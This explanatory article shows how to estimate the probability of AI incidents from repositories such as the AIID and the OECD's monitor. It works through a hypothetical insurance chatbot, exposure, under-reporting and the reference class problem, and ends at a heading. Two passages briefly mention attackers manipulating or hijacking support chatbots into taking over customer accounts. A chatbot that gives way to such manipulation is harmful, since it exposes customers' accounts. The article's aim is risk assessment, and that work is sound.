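# Estimating the likelihood of AI incidents from similar past incidents

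## How past incidents are used to judge a new AI system

An AI incident repository collects records of AI systems that have caused harm or come close to it. The best known are the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC), and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), which the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compiles from news reports. An organisation about to deploy an AI system can search these records for cases similar to its own. The OECD's *AI Incidents* page gives this as one reason to collect them. The records document the features of systems that have done harm, and people assessing new systems can look for the same features. This can reveal failures that nobody on the project had thought of, but estimating how likely those failures are from the same records is much harder.

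In a hypothetical example, an insurance company plans to put a chatbot on its website to answer customers' questions about their policies and claims. The company expects the chatbot to hold one million conversations a year. Before the launch, the company's risk officer wants to know how likely a harmful failure is.

### The terms, applied to the insurer

Suppose the chatbot wrongly tells a customer that her home policy covers flooding. She believes it, buys no flood cover, and loses several thousand dollars when the river rises. This is an AI incident, an event in which an AI system contributes to actual harm. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which sets out the OECD's definitions, classes financial loss as harm to property, so the case qualifies. It also passes the test for AIID editors in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton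 and McGregor, 2026), because the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

If the chatbot gives the same wrong answer but nobody relies on it, the AIID's editors would usually treat the error as an "issue" or an ordinary product fault. The chatbot's tendency to misread flood exclusions is still a hazard, meaning an event or condition that could plausibly lead to an incident.

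Now suppose the customer is about to cancel a separate flood policy because of what the chatbot told her, but a human agent notices the mistake and stops her. This is a near miss, and sources disagree about how to classify it. Atherton and McGregor count it as an incident because someone outside the system prevented the harm. They usually would not count it if the chatbot's own filter had caught the error. Perset and Aranda classify near misses as hazards, while *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) classifies them as incidents. Whether this event adds to the incident count therefore depends on the definition used.

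Incident counts also mean little without exposure, the amount of use in which an incident could have happened. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) define exposure as the opportunity for harm to occur, and ask analysts to specify who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period. Some of the insurer's million conversations a year, such as requests to change an address, could not lead to bad advice about floods. If one conversation in five concerns what a policy covers, the exposure for that failure is 200,000 conversations, and the rate per relevant conversation is five times the rate across all conversations.

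The incident rate is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, such as two customers losing money through bad advice per million conversations. Likelihood, in the everyday sense, is the probability of at least one incident of a stated kind in a stated amount of use. At two incidents per million and a million conversations a year, the insurer should expect two cases a year on average, and the chance of at least one is about 86 percent if conversations fail independently of each other. At ten per million, it is above 99.9 percent. For a system with this much use, asking whether it will ever harm anyone is often uninformative because the answer is yes. The risk officer learns more by asking about one kind of failure at a time and how bad it would be, since risk as Perset and Aranda describe it depends on severity as well as probability.

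The last quantity is the reporting probability, the chance that an incident which happens ends up in a given repository. The customer with the flooded house may settle with the company and tell no one else, or she may go to a newspaper, whose story an AIID editor later finds. If one such case in fifty reaches the database, the reporting probability is 2 percent. People have estimated this probability in aviation. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 percent of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the US aviation regulator's reporting systems. For AI, Mengesha and colleagues treat a repository's count as only a lower bound on the harm.

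### From a description to an estimate

The insurer describes its new system, retrieves similar past incidents, judges which of them apply, and uses those to estimate the likelihood of an incident.

An insurer planning a chatbot could look for similar past incidents by the name of the model behind it. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) calls matching by tool or vendor name the most obvious approach and the least reliable. A popular model will have incidents from many unrelated applications, while an incident involving a different model may reflect the same risk the insurer faces. The paper presents a method from the AI governance company Trustible that compares systems by intended use. Incident reports seldom explain what the system was for, and a company's own paperwork mixes the purpose with notes on data handling and review status. Trustible therefore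 has a language model write a short statement of purpose for each incident and each planned system. The insurer's might read "answers policyholders' questions about cover and claims by text chat."

A checklist can also be used to judge a new AI system. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) presents a tool for teams at an early stage of product design. A language model assigns the product one value in each of eight categories, including application domain, target users, deployment setting and type of output.

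Retrieval can be a simple keyword search. A search for "insurance chatbot" would find incidents in insurance but miss a bank's chatbot that misquoted loan terms. Trustible's method instead turns each statement of purpose into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together, and looks for the nearest incidents. RiskLens weights the matching categories, adds a text-similarity score, and shows the five incidents with the highest totals. A rule that scores how alike two cases are is called a similarity measure.

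Even when a past incident scores high, a person still has to decide whether it is relevant. One example in the AIID guide is a support chatbot that an attacker manipulates into transferring control of an account. The insurer should worry about this if its chatbot can change account details, but hardly at all if the chatbot can only read policy documents. The statement of purpose might be identical in both cases. When Tang and colleagues had 21 people familiar with AI try RiskLens, the participants raised considerations that the eight categories had left out, and the team added 13 new ones, including existing safeguards, vulnerable groups and jurisdiction. A product can also change a great deal under one brand name, so a record from 2022 may describe a technical system that no longer exists.

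The next step is to convert the matching incidents into a probability. Suppose the search leaves four incidents in which customer-service chatbots cost people money through wrong advice, and all the chatbots that could have produced such a record held 200 million conversations in total. If one incident in ten reached the repository, about 40 incidents happened, or 0.2 per million conversations, and the insurer has a roughly 18 percent chance of at least one incident in its first year. If only one in a thousand reached it, the same four records imply 4,000 incidents, or 20 per million conversations, and the insurer is almost certain to have one. The risk officer cannot tell from the four records which reporting rate is right. Both estimates also assume that the insurer's chatbot is exactly as error-prone as the average of the others, which a similarity search does not establish.

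### A list of failures and a probability

By judging which past incidents apply, the insurer gets a list of plausible failures, such as wrong advice about cover and hijacked accounts. Estimating their probability is a further step that needs different evidence, though people often call both steps "assessing the risk".

One well-documented incident is enough to put a failure on the list of possible failures, however rarely it occurs. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) gives the example of a risk officer at a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. A search for "translate" brings up 40 reports, some of them about a man who was arrested after the software translated his post of "good morning" as "attack them". Without needing to know how often such mistakes happen, the officer learns from the reports that no technical fix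 can rule them out, but that clearly labeling machine-translated text reduces the danger. The list may be too short, however, and Kornilova and colleagues warn that finding no matching incident is not evidence that there is no risk.

The insurer needs more than a list if it wants to set aside money for claims against its chatbot or buy cover for it from someone else. Somebody has to estimate the probability and cost of those claims. Wei and Heim mention estimating risk for insurance policies as one use of incident data.

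A relevance score is easy to confuse with a failure rate because both are numbers. The software tool RiskLens gives each past incident a relevance score between 0 and 1. To train the scorer, Tang and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rate 50,000 pairs of products and incidents from 1 to 5 on six qualities, such as contextual relevance and factual accuracy, and averaged the ratings. A score of 0.8 is therefore a prediction that GPT-4o would find the incident highly relevant to the product, not that 80 percent of such products fail in that way. The tool also displays a rating labeled "likelihood", which expresses how plausible a similar failure seems and which users can adjust. Neither number measures how often failures occur per conversation.

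*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, states that its counts do not estimate incidence or prevalence, because it samples only the failures that people disclose. Atherton and McGregor tell researchers not to present counts from the AI Incident Database (AIID) as comparative safety rates unless they have a defensible figure for exposure and can explain clearly what the database leaves out.

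### Where the method comes from

Case-based reasoning is the computer science term for solving a new problem by recalling a similar old one. In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) trace its roots in AI to Roger Schank's work on memory and reminding in the early 1980s. Janet Kolodner built CYRUS, arguably the first case-based reasoning program, at Yale to answer questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US secretary of state. Aamodt and Plaza give the example of a physician who is reminded of a patient seen two weeks earlier and reuses that diagnosis, assuming that the two patients share important symptoms and not just something irrelevant like hair colour. They describe the method as a cycle in which the reasoner retrieves the most similar case, reuses its solution, adapting it as needed, tests and repairs the result, and stores the experience for future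 use.

*Contribution of case based reasoning in the exploitation of return of experience* (Maalel and Hadj Mabrouk, 2012) describes an early application to railway accidents, a prototype built on 70 train collision scenarios, each described with eight parameters. An expert enters a new scenario, sets the weight of each parameter, and receives the five most similar old scenarios with a similarity percentage for each. In the paper's demonstration, the tool drew a single remedy from the old cases, "Check the actual docking", which the expert could accept or replace before the tool stored the new case. Maalel and Hadj Mabrouk chose to have the tool output a preventive measure because, in their view, existing uses of accident records produced statistics and neglected the lessons that could be learned from the accidents.

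Case-based reasoning covers the insurer's work through judging which past incidents apply, but it has no step for converting them into a probability. Its practice of checking a solution by its outcome also does not work as well for insurers. A physician who reuses a treatment soon sees whether the patient recovers, but an insurer that estimates a 5 percent yearly chance of a serious incident learns very little about the estimate's accuracy from one year without a serious incident.

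McGregor applied the idea to AI failures in the 2020 proposal for the AIID, which was meant to answer the question "what can go wrong when someone deploys this system". The proposal drew on aviation's shared records of accidents and lesser events, such as a cockpit fire that the crew puts out in time. It also drew on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, which assigns a number to every publicly disclosed software security flaw and held 141,076 of them at the time.

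Neither aviation incident records nor the CVE is a close model for AI. Aircraft share a well-defined setting, as McGregor noted, while AI systems can be used anywhere. Airlines also know how far they fly, so McGregor could report in a 2020 paper that aviation deaths per passenger mile had fallen 81-fold since 1970. Nobody keeps a comparable tally of use for AI systems in general. The CVE lists software flaws, which exist in the code whether or not anyone encounters them. Kornilova and colleagues point out that many AI harms don't come from such a flaw. A hiring model that reproduces the bias in its training data does what its designers trained it to do, and the harm arises when an employer uses it. McGregor concedes in the 2020 paper that researchers would find it difficult to show how the rate of incidents in policing changes over time. A search of the new database for "policing" returned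 14 incidents.

### What the insurer would need to know

Estimating a probability requires records detailed enough to compare. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), the existing databases mostly hold high-level information from public reports and voluntary submissions. If a record states only that a chatbot gave a customer wrong advice, the insurer cannot tell whether the chatbot was given the policy text or whether a person checked its answers. Two chatbots with the same purpose may fail at very different rates, so the similarity measure has to pick out the features that make failures more or less frequent, which is harder than finding incidents worth reading about.

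Exposure and reporting are even harder to assess because the repository doesn't contain the necessary facts. Analysts rarely know how many conversations other companies' chatbots have, so they use proxies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) describes a model that combines AIID records with proxies for exposure and uses Google search trends to separate real changes in risk from surges of public attention. Reporting also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, describes how public attention to AI raises the AIID's counts, while reduced coverage of incidents that have become routine lowers them.

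The insurer's own logs are one source that no repository can match. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends audit data from the organisations that run AI systems as the most direct way to get the missing denominators. In a trial of 20,000 conversations, with staff checking every answer, the insurer would know the exposure exactly, miss few errors and measure common mistakes well. But the trial would have only a 2 percent chance of turning up a failure that occurs once in a million conversations, and rare failures are the reason for consulting other people's incidents. In Mengesha and colleagues' method, the analyst declines to give an estimate when experts can only offer a range and that range spans more than a factor of 100. The insurer's two assumptions about reporting, one incident in ten and one in a thousand, already differ by a factor of 100, before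 any doubt about the 200 million conversations.

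## The theory of estimating probability from similar cases

Decision theorists have worked out formally how a person could turn similar past cases into a probability. Billot, Gilboa and colleagues (2005), in *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, begin with a physician who has to tell a patient how likely each outcome of a treatment is. She has the records of many earlier patients, but they differ from this one in age, heart condition and much else. If she uses only exact matches, she may have a handful of records or none. If she counts every record equally, she throws away what she knows about the patient in front of her. The proposal is that she use all the records and give more weight to the patients who are more alike:

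$$P(\text{outcome}) = \frac{\text{total similarity of past cases with that outcome}}{\text{total similarity of all past cases}}$$

If she judges all past patients equally similar, her estimate is the ordinary frequency. If she gives exact matches a similarity of 1 and everyone else 0, her estimate is the frequency among exact matches. Most similarity measures fall between the two.

The insurer could apply the formula to other companies' chatbot launches. The similarities and outcomes below are invented.

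| Earlier chatbot | Similarity | First year |
|---|---|---|
| Another insurer's | 1.0 | minor incident |
| A bank's | 0.8 | no incident |
| An airline's | 0.6 | no incident |
| A clinic's | 0.4 | serious incident |
| A shoe shop's | 0.2 | no incident |

The similarities add up to 3.0. The three launches without an incident account for 1.6 of that, so the formula gives a 53 percent chance of no incident in the first year, a 33 percent chance of a minor incident and a 13 percent chance of a serious one. Counting each launch equally would give 60, 20 and 20 percent.

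### The axiom behind the formula

Many other formulas would also favour similar cases. The argument for this one rests mainly on a condition that Billot and colleagues call the concatenation axiom. It says that if a person forms one belief from one database and another belief from a second, her belief after pooling the two must lie between them. *On the definition of objective probabilities by empirical similarity* (Gilboa, Lieberman and Schmeidler, 2009) gives the example of Mary, who is considering an operation and asks two doctors from different hospitals. The doctors reason in the same way but have seen different patients. If both tell her that the operation is more likely to succeed than fail, she would not expect them to change their minds after exchanging records.

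Suppose the insurer knows only about the first two launches in the table and a consultant knows only about the other three. The insurer would put the chance of a quiet year at 44 percent and the consultant would put it at 67 percent. The pooled figure of 53 percent is closer to the insurer's estimate because the insurer's two cases account for 1.8 of the 3.0 units of similarity.

The theorem has two more conditions. First, the order of the cases must not matter, although a person who thinks recent cases are more informative can record the date as a feature and let it affect similarity. Second, the beliefs that different databases produce must not all lie on one straight line, which requires at least three possible outcomes. Anyone whose beliefs meet all the conditions is averaging over past cases with a fixed positive weight for each, and the weights are unique except for their scale. To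 derive the formula above, Billot and colleagues also assume that an outcome nobody has observed gets probability zero and that renaming the outcomes changes nothing except the names. Wang's (2019) comment on the paper, also titled *Probabilities as Similarity-Weighted Frequencies*, extended the result to situations in which several cases lead to the same belief.

The proof of the 2005 theorem needs three outcomes. With three outcomes, every possible belief is a point in a triangle. The axiom places the belief from a mixed database on a line between two known points and also on a second line, so the belief must be the point where the lines cross. With two outcomes, all the points lie on a single line, so the axiom only shows that the belief is somewhere between two known points. The theorem therefore does not cover "incident or no incident", which has only two outcomes. Gilboa, Lieberman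 and Schmeidler derived the same formula for two outcomes separately in 2006.

The theorem's conditions make a person's estimates consistent, but the estimates can still be badly wrong because the conditions do not determine which similarity measure to use. Billot and colleagues regard that choice as an empirical question. They intend the formula for databases that are large, but not large enough to supply exact matches. With a single past case, the formula gives that case's outcome a probability of 1, which they call extreme. A search that leaves four relevant incidents is much closer to the single case than to a large database. The formula also gives zero probability to anything unobserved, which is a poor rule for new technology. Statisticians have other ways to bound the chance of an event with no precedent.

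### Learning similarity from outcomes

Gilboa and colleagues propose letting past outcomes determine the similarity measure. Each case is a list of numbers, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, and each feature gets a weight. The distance between two cases is

$$d = \sqrt{w_1(x_1-x_1')^2 + \dots + w_m(x_m-x_m')^2}$$

and their similarity is $e^{-d}$. Identical cases have a similarity of 1, cases at distance 1 have 0.37, and cases at distance 3 have 0.05. To test a set of weights, the analyst hides one past case, predicts its outcome from the others with the similarity formula, and squares the error. She repeats this for every case and keeps the weights with the smallest total. If chatbots whose answers a person checks fail much less often than others, human checking will get a large weight, whatever anyone believed beforehand. Lieberman (2010), in *Asymptotic Theory for Empirical Similarity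 Models*, proved that, for data that really do follow this kind of formula plus random noise, a closely related way of estimating the weights approaches the right values as cases accumulate.

Gilboa and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses trends, because a weighted average can never exceed the highest value that goes into it. In their example, an event happened in 10 percent of cases where a feature had the value 1, 20 percent where it was 2, 30 percent where it was 3 and 40 percent where it was 4. For a new case with the value 5, the natural guess is 50 percent, but the formula cannot go above 40. An insurer would have this problem with a chatbot more autonomous than any before it.

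Learning the similarity measure also undermines the argument for the formula. The concatenation axiom assumes that a case keeps its weight when more cases arrive, but learning from the new cases changes the weights. Gilboa and colleagues suggest updating the measure only from time to time and treating it as fixed in between, a solution they call awkward.

Causal links between cases are, to my mind, a more serious difficulty for AI incidents.

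Gilboa and colleagues give the example of war. Governments learn from past wars, which changes the chance of the next one, so an estimate based on how often wars broke out can mislead. AI incidents also affect each other. A developer who reads about another company's failure may fix the same fault in their own system, and an attacker who reads about it may cause the same failure elsewhere. Incident repositories exist partly to encourage such fixes.

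### A database that holds only failures

When the two possible outcomes are failure and success, the formula estimates the probability of failure by dividing the total similarity of past failures to the new case by the total similarity of all past cases to it. An incident repository contains only failures, so the two totals are equal and the estimated probability is always 1, whatever the system and however the analyst measures similarity.

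The weights in a similarity measure cannot be learned from incident records alone. When every stored case is a failure, any set of weights predicts every case perfectly, so the records provide no information about which features make failure more likely.

The formula also needs cases where nothing went wrong, but nobody keeps a repository of uneventful chatbot deployments. If four failures have a total similarity of 3 and fifty uneventful deployments have a total similarity of 27, the formula gives 3/(3 + 27), or 10 percent. Deployments are also hard to count, since one may be a pilot with a thousand conversations and another may handle fifty million. Gilboa and colleagues raise the same objection to counting wars, where splitting or merging cases changes the frequency.

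Counting conversations solves part of this problem. If the analyst treats all conversations in a group of similar chatbots as equally similar to the insurer's, the formula reduces to the number of conversations that led to an incident divided by the total number of conversations. She no longer needs a record of each uneventful conversation, only the total, which is the exposure.

### Exposure, incident rate and reporting

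She also has to allow for incidents that never reached the repository. Brennan, Bannick and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data*, set out the standard model. The true number of events follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of rare and independent events, with some average. Each event then enters the record with a fixed probability. The recorded count also follows a Poisson distribution, and its average is the true average times the reporting probability. Since the true average is the exposure times the incident rate,

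**expected recorded incidents = exposure × incident rate × reporting probability**

and the analyst can estimate the rate by dividing the recorded incidents by the other two factors.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wider search finds 12 analogs in which customer-service chatbots cost people money through wrong advice. Suppose also that comparable chatbots held 400 million conversations in the same period, and that the reporting probability is between 1 and 10 percent.

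| Reporting probability | Actual incidents | Rate per million conversations | Expected in the insurer's year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 120 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1% | 1,200 | 3 | 3 | 95% |

The last column is the chance of at least one incident, $1-e^{-\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the expected number of incidents in the insurer's one million conversations. Even if every incident had reached the repository, the chance would be 3 percent, which is the lowest it can be for this count and this exposure.

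The count of 12 is partly due to chance. The true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 21, which widens the range to between 14 and more than 99 percent. A larger database would reduce the effect of chance but not the uncertainty about reporting. With 1,200 records from 40 billion conversations, the estimate would still range from 26 to 95 percent.

The counts alone cannot show which reporting probability is right because, as Brennan and colleagues note, the assumption that every event was reported always fits the data. Statisticians try to separate the number of events from the reporting probability by adding information about what affects each. In simulations with 50 observations each, repeated 5,000 times, Brennan and colleagues found that this could fail completely, with estimates too scattered to show whether a factor raised or lowered the reporting probability, no matter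 how strong its effect.

Outside information helps to estimate the reporting rate. Brennan and colleagues describe a study of tuberculosis in Brazil that based its assumption about overall reporting on World Health Organization estimates. The study's results depended strongly on that assumption. A researcher could also find a group with complete reporting. For chatbots, the researcher could use data from a few companies that log every complaint and check how many of the logged incidents also appear in the repository.

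Without such a check, the analyst can treat the reporting probability as one more unknown, as *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* (2018) does, and average over its possible values. This gives a single number, but that number can change a lot with how the values are weighted, even when the analyst knows nothing more about reporting. If the risk officer considers every reporting probability between 1 and 10 percent equally plausible, the chance of at least one incident is 48 percent. If she instead considers 1 to 2 percent as plausible as 5 to 10 percent, because each range is a doubling, the chance is about 61 percent.

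Reports can arrive months after an incident, so the latest counts can look too low. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* estimates the usual delay and uses it to correct them. Under-reporting is harder to correct for when incidents cause further incidents, as when a trick for hijacking chatbots spreads online. *Modelling Under-Reported Data* (2025) simulates counts that depend on earlier counts and then hides some of the events, which makes the link between one period and the next look weaker than it is. Dividing every count by the true reporting probability restores the average level but not the link, since it scales both periods by the same factor. An analyst could therefore get last year's average right and still underestimate how fast the trick will spread.

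### Combining counts with prior beliefs

Once the chatbot is running, the insurer will also have its own evidence. A common way to combine it with earlier beliefs is gamma-Poisson updating. The gamma distribution describes uncertainty about a rate, and its two parameters work like an imaginary earlier record. Gamma(*a*, *b*) is equivalent to observing *a* incidents in *b* units of exposure, with an average rate of *a*/*b*. When new data arrive, the analyst adds the new incidents to *a* and the new exposure to *b*. Lancaster University's *Bayesian statistics* lists this rule among the standard results for updating a prior.

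Nuclear engineers use Bayesian updating for events that rarely happen at any one plant. In a training example from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the prior for a plant losing its outside power supply is Gamma(1.58, 43.96 reactor-years), an average of 0.036 events a year. The plant in the example had one such event in 9.2 years, a rate of 0.11 a year. Updating the prior with this record gives Gamma(2.58, 53.16 reactor-years), an average of 0.049 a year, which is still closer to the prior average than to the plant's own rate.

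For the chatbot, the risk officer might choose Gamma(2, 1.5), with exposure in millions of conversations. Its average is 1.3 incidents per million, and it puts about 90 percent of the probability between 0.24 and 3.2, close to the range from the 12 analogs. Before launch, this implies a 64 percent chance of at least one incident in the first year. If no incident occurs that year, the distribution becomes Gamma(2, 2.5) and the chance for the second year falls to 49 percent. If three occur, the distribution becomes Gamma(5, 2.5) and the chance rises to 81 percent. These figures assume that the insurer notices every incident its chatbot causes.

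Because the 12 records are incomplete, the exposure to add in the rule is 400 million conversations times the reporting probability, which is 40 million at 10 percent and 4 million at 1 percent. Starting from a very weak prior, the 95 percent range is roughly 0.16 to 0.51 incidents per million conversations if the reporting probability is 10 percent, and 1.6 to 5.1 if it is 1 percent. Each range looks precise, but the two do not overlap.

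The insurer's own experience can help decide between the two rates. The chance of an incident-free first year is 74 percent if the rate is 0.3 incidents per million and 5 percent if it is 3 per million. If the risk officer thought the two rates equally plausible beforehand, then after an incident-free year she should favour the lower one by about 15 to 1. This evidence is only about her own chatbot, though, which may be safer than the average.

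### The reference class problem

All of these calculations assumed that 400 million conversations were "comparable". Suppose that 20 million of them, and 2 of the 12 incidents, involved insurance chatbots. At a reporting probability of 10 percent, customer-service chatbots overall have 0.3 incidents per million conversations, but insurance chatbots have 1 per million. The insurer's chance of an incident in its first year is 26 percent at the first rate and 63 percent at the second. Its chatbot belongs to both groups, and to many others, such as chatbots that run on the same model or that can read customer accounts. Philosophers call the problem of choosing which group to use the reference class problem.

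The traditional advice, which goes back to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest class with reliable figures. But narrow classes contain few cases. A count of two incidents is compatible with an underlying average anywhere from about 0.24 to 7.2, so insurance chatbots may be no worse than other chatbots. If the insurer narrows the class to cases that match its own chatbot in every respect, it will have no cases left.

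A case can also belong to two narrower classes that give different probabilities. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) retells a puzzle about a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 10 paid. Nine of the 10 former Boy Scouts in the crowd paid, and so did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is a Canadian former Boy Scout. The chance that he sneaked in is 99 percent if he counts as a spectator, 10 percent as a former scout and 33 percent as a Canadian, and there are no figures for other Canadian former scouts. Reichenbach thought that in such a case one could only collect more data. *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem* (Thorn, 2019) instead proposes a formal way to reach a conclusion when only the frequencies for the two overlapping classes are known.

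The problem matters to lawyers because each side in a trial can pick the class that suits it. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, argues that choosing a class is the same task as choosing a statistical model. A class that is too narrow fits the noise, like a curve drawn through every point, while a class that is too broad misses real differences. Statisticians have criteria that reward fit and penalise complexity, and courts could use them to compare classes. One of these, the Akaike information criterion, adds a two-point penalty for each additional rate in the model. Giving insurance chatbots their own rate improves the fit to the invented data by 2.2 points, so the split scores better by only 0.2 points, which is too small a margin for the risk officer to rely on much.

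Cheng admits that such criteria only rank the classes that someone has proposed. That is enough for a court, which has to decide between two parties, but the insurer has no opponent to propose a better class. *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem* (Franklin, 2010), a reply to Cheng, instead suggests using methods that select the features that matter for the outcome. Those methods also need outcome data, and incident records include only cases in which an incident occurred.

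With similarity weighting, a forecaster does not have to choose a single class. If a conversation with another kind of customer-service chatbot counts half as much as one with an insurance chatbot, the weighted records are 2 + 5 = 7 and the weighted exposure is 20 + 190 = 210 million conversations. If 10 percent of incidents are reported, the rate is 0.33 incidents per million conversations and the chance of an incident in the first year is 28 percent. If the other conversations count only a tenth as much, the chance is 40 percent. The forecaster must now choose a similarity measure instead of a class, which Gilboa and colleagues consider progress because people can estimate the measure from data.

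Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions and can check them. Suppose two models predict which patients will return to hospital, and they often disagree. An analyst puts the patients for whom the first model gives a clearly higher probability than the second in one group, and those for whom it gives a clearly lower one in another. At least one of these groups is large, and in it the two models' average predictions are far apart, so at least one average must be far from the actual rate of return. She corrects that model, which makes it more accurate, and repeats this until the two rarely disagree. In Roth and Tolbert's illustration, about 34,000 cases are enough to bring two reasonably good models within 5 percentage points of each other for 95 percent of patients.

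The insurer could use this for common errors, such as answers that customers have to query. It does not work as well for rare incidents. A model that predicts 0.3 incidents per million conversations and one that predicts 3 per million agree to within 5 percentage points on every conversation, but the second predicts ten times as many incidents over a year. Roth and Tolbert also accept that no amount of data resolves the problem for an individual case, such as a company's single planned chatbot.

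### What the counts show without exposure data

Some questions can be answered without knowing the exposure. Suppose a repository holds 40 incidents with customer-service chatbots, of which 20 involve costly wrong advice, 10 involve leaks of personal data and 10 involve abusive replies. If all three could have happened in the same conversations and were equally likely to be reported, exposure and reporting probability cancel out, and the true mix is also 50, 25 and 25 percent. The insurer could use these percentages to divide its testing budget. It could also use one known rate to estimate another. For example, if its own logs show two cases of costly wrong advice per million conversations, it should expect about one data leak per million.

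It is a strong assumption that all types of incident are equally likely to be reported. An abusive reply is easy to notice and share, but a customer may never learn that the chatbot misled her. If 10 percent of abusive replies reach the repository but only 2 percent of the other incidents do, the true mix is 63 percent wrong advice, 31 percent leaks and 6 percent abuse. Mengesha and colleagues note that databases built from news reports over-represent sudden, dramatic harms relative to slow, diffuse ones. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors, warns that such databases also over-represent large, English-speaking companies. This distorts the mix if those companies' systems fail in different ways from everyone else's.

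Comparing incident rates over time requires knowing only how much exposure has grown, not its level. If recorded incidents double while conversations triple, the incident rate has fallen by a third, provided that the reporting probability stayed the same. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute figures because a stable bias cancels out. But the bias may not be stable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that growing under-reporting in the AIID heavily outweighs the extra reports that come with public attention. If so, part of the apparent fall in the example would be due to reduced reporting.

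Recorded incidents can be used to compare the rates of different kinds of system if the same share of incidents is reported for each. For example, if fully automated chatbots then have twice as many recorded incidents per conversation as chatbots with human review, their true rate is also twice as high. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* proposes bounds on such differences that widen as the share of unreported incidents grows. It also recommends calculating how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away a difference. To explain away a doubled rate, a cause such as careless management would have to make both full automation and incidents at least 3.4 times as likely.

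## What AI incident repositories record

All of these calculations start from a count of incidents, which varies widely between repositories. In spring 2026, Mengesha and colleagues found 1,460 incidents in the AIID, compared with 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's AIM. Both rely mostly on news coverage and probably draw on many of the same articles, but they find articles differently and have different rules for what counts as an incident and when two articles describe the same one.

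Both have grown since then. In September 2026 the newest record on the AIID's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, was Incident 1697. The number of incidents is probably a little lower, because editors retire a number when they merge duplicate records. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* (AIM) listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards in November 2026, including about 12,000 incidents if their share was the same as in the spring. Six weeks earlier it had listed about 17,991 entries, so it was growing by some 22 a day, or about 150 a week. By comparison, the AIID's editors added 148 entries in total between May and July 2026 (Atherton, 2026, *AI Incident Roundup*).

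### How events get into a repository

| | AIID | AIM |
|---|---|---|
| Latest size | Numbering up to 1697 (September 2026) | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) |
| Definition of an incident | Alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system | Event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment |
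| Possible future harm | Kept apart as "issues" | Listed with incidents as "hazards", with a filter to separate them |
| Sources | Mostly news articles, plus legal filings, academic articles and social media posts | News articles |
| Who decides on inclusion | Human editors | Language models |
| Main fields | Title, date, short description, developer, deployer, harmed parties, systems involved | Title, summary, country, industry, harm type, severity, affected groups, business function, autonomy level, task |

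The AIID depends on people who send in articles. Mengesha and colleagues report that 123 named contributors had made 4,932 submissions by spring 2026, and anonymous contributors had made another 934. Most contributors submit an article when they happen to read about an incident, though some set up keyword alerts or use Google Translate to search in other languages.

An AIID editor then asks five questions from the guide by Atherton and McGregor. Is there a specific event? Does the source identify an AI system? Did that system help to cause the harm? Was there harm or near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience? Does at least one source support the essential facts? For example, a chatbot outage that draws thousands of complaints does not qualify unless it had a serious consequence, such as interrupting emergency care. Editors do not investigate whether a claim is true, which is why many titles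 contain the word "reportedly". In one entry from September 2026, a doctor's AI transcription software reportedly added a false claim of drug use to an Australian patient's medical record.

The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes how the monitor, AIM, uses language models to select and classify events. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 of the events each day involve AI. A small model, GPT-4o mini, discards those that seem irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common label. If two out of three articles describe only a possible harm, an event first classified as an incident becomes a hazard. Another model uses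 three of the articles to write the summary and fill in the other fields. The OECD gives both 10 and 30 as the average number of events included each day. It does not check whether the articles are accurate.

This process produces many entries that are not about a particular event. In November 2026, the OECD's hazards included a forecast that Germany could lose 800,000 jobs to AI over 15 years, and Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed US ban on Chinese data-centre components. The OECD's software also classed a general United Nations warning about advanced AI as a hazard, because no specific harm had happened yet. It classed a survey as an incident. The survey found that employers had asked 19 percent of US workers replaced by AI to come back. The AIID's editors would normally exclude the forecast, and would treat the survey as an issue at most.

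AIAAIC has a broader scope than either. It describes its repository as covering "incidents and controversies driven by and relating to AI, algorithms, and automation", so an entry need not involve AI in the narrow sense or a proven harm. It publishes the records as an online spreadsheet that anyone can copy and filter. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) used these records to classify privacy and ethical incidents by type and by the circumstances that contributed to them. An insurer could use the records the same way to find possible failures, but would have to remove the controversies before counting incidents.

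### What counts as one incident

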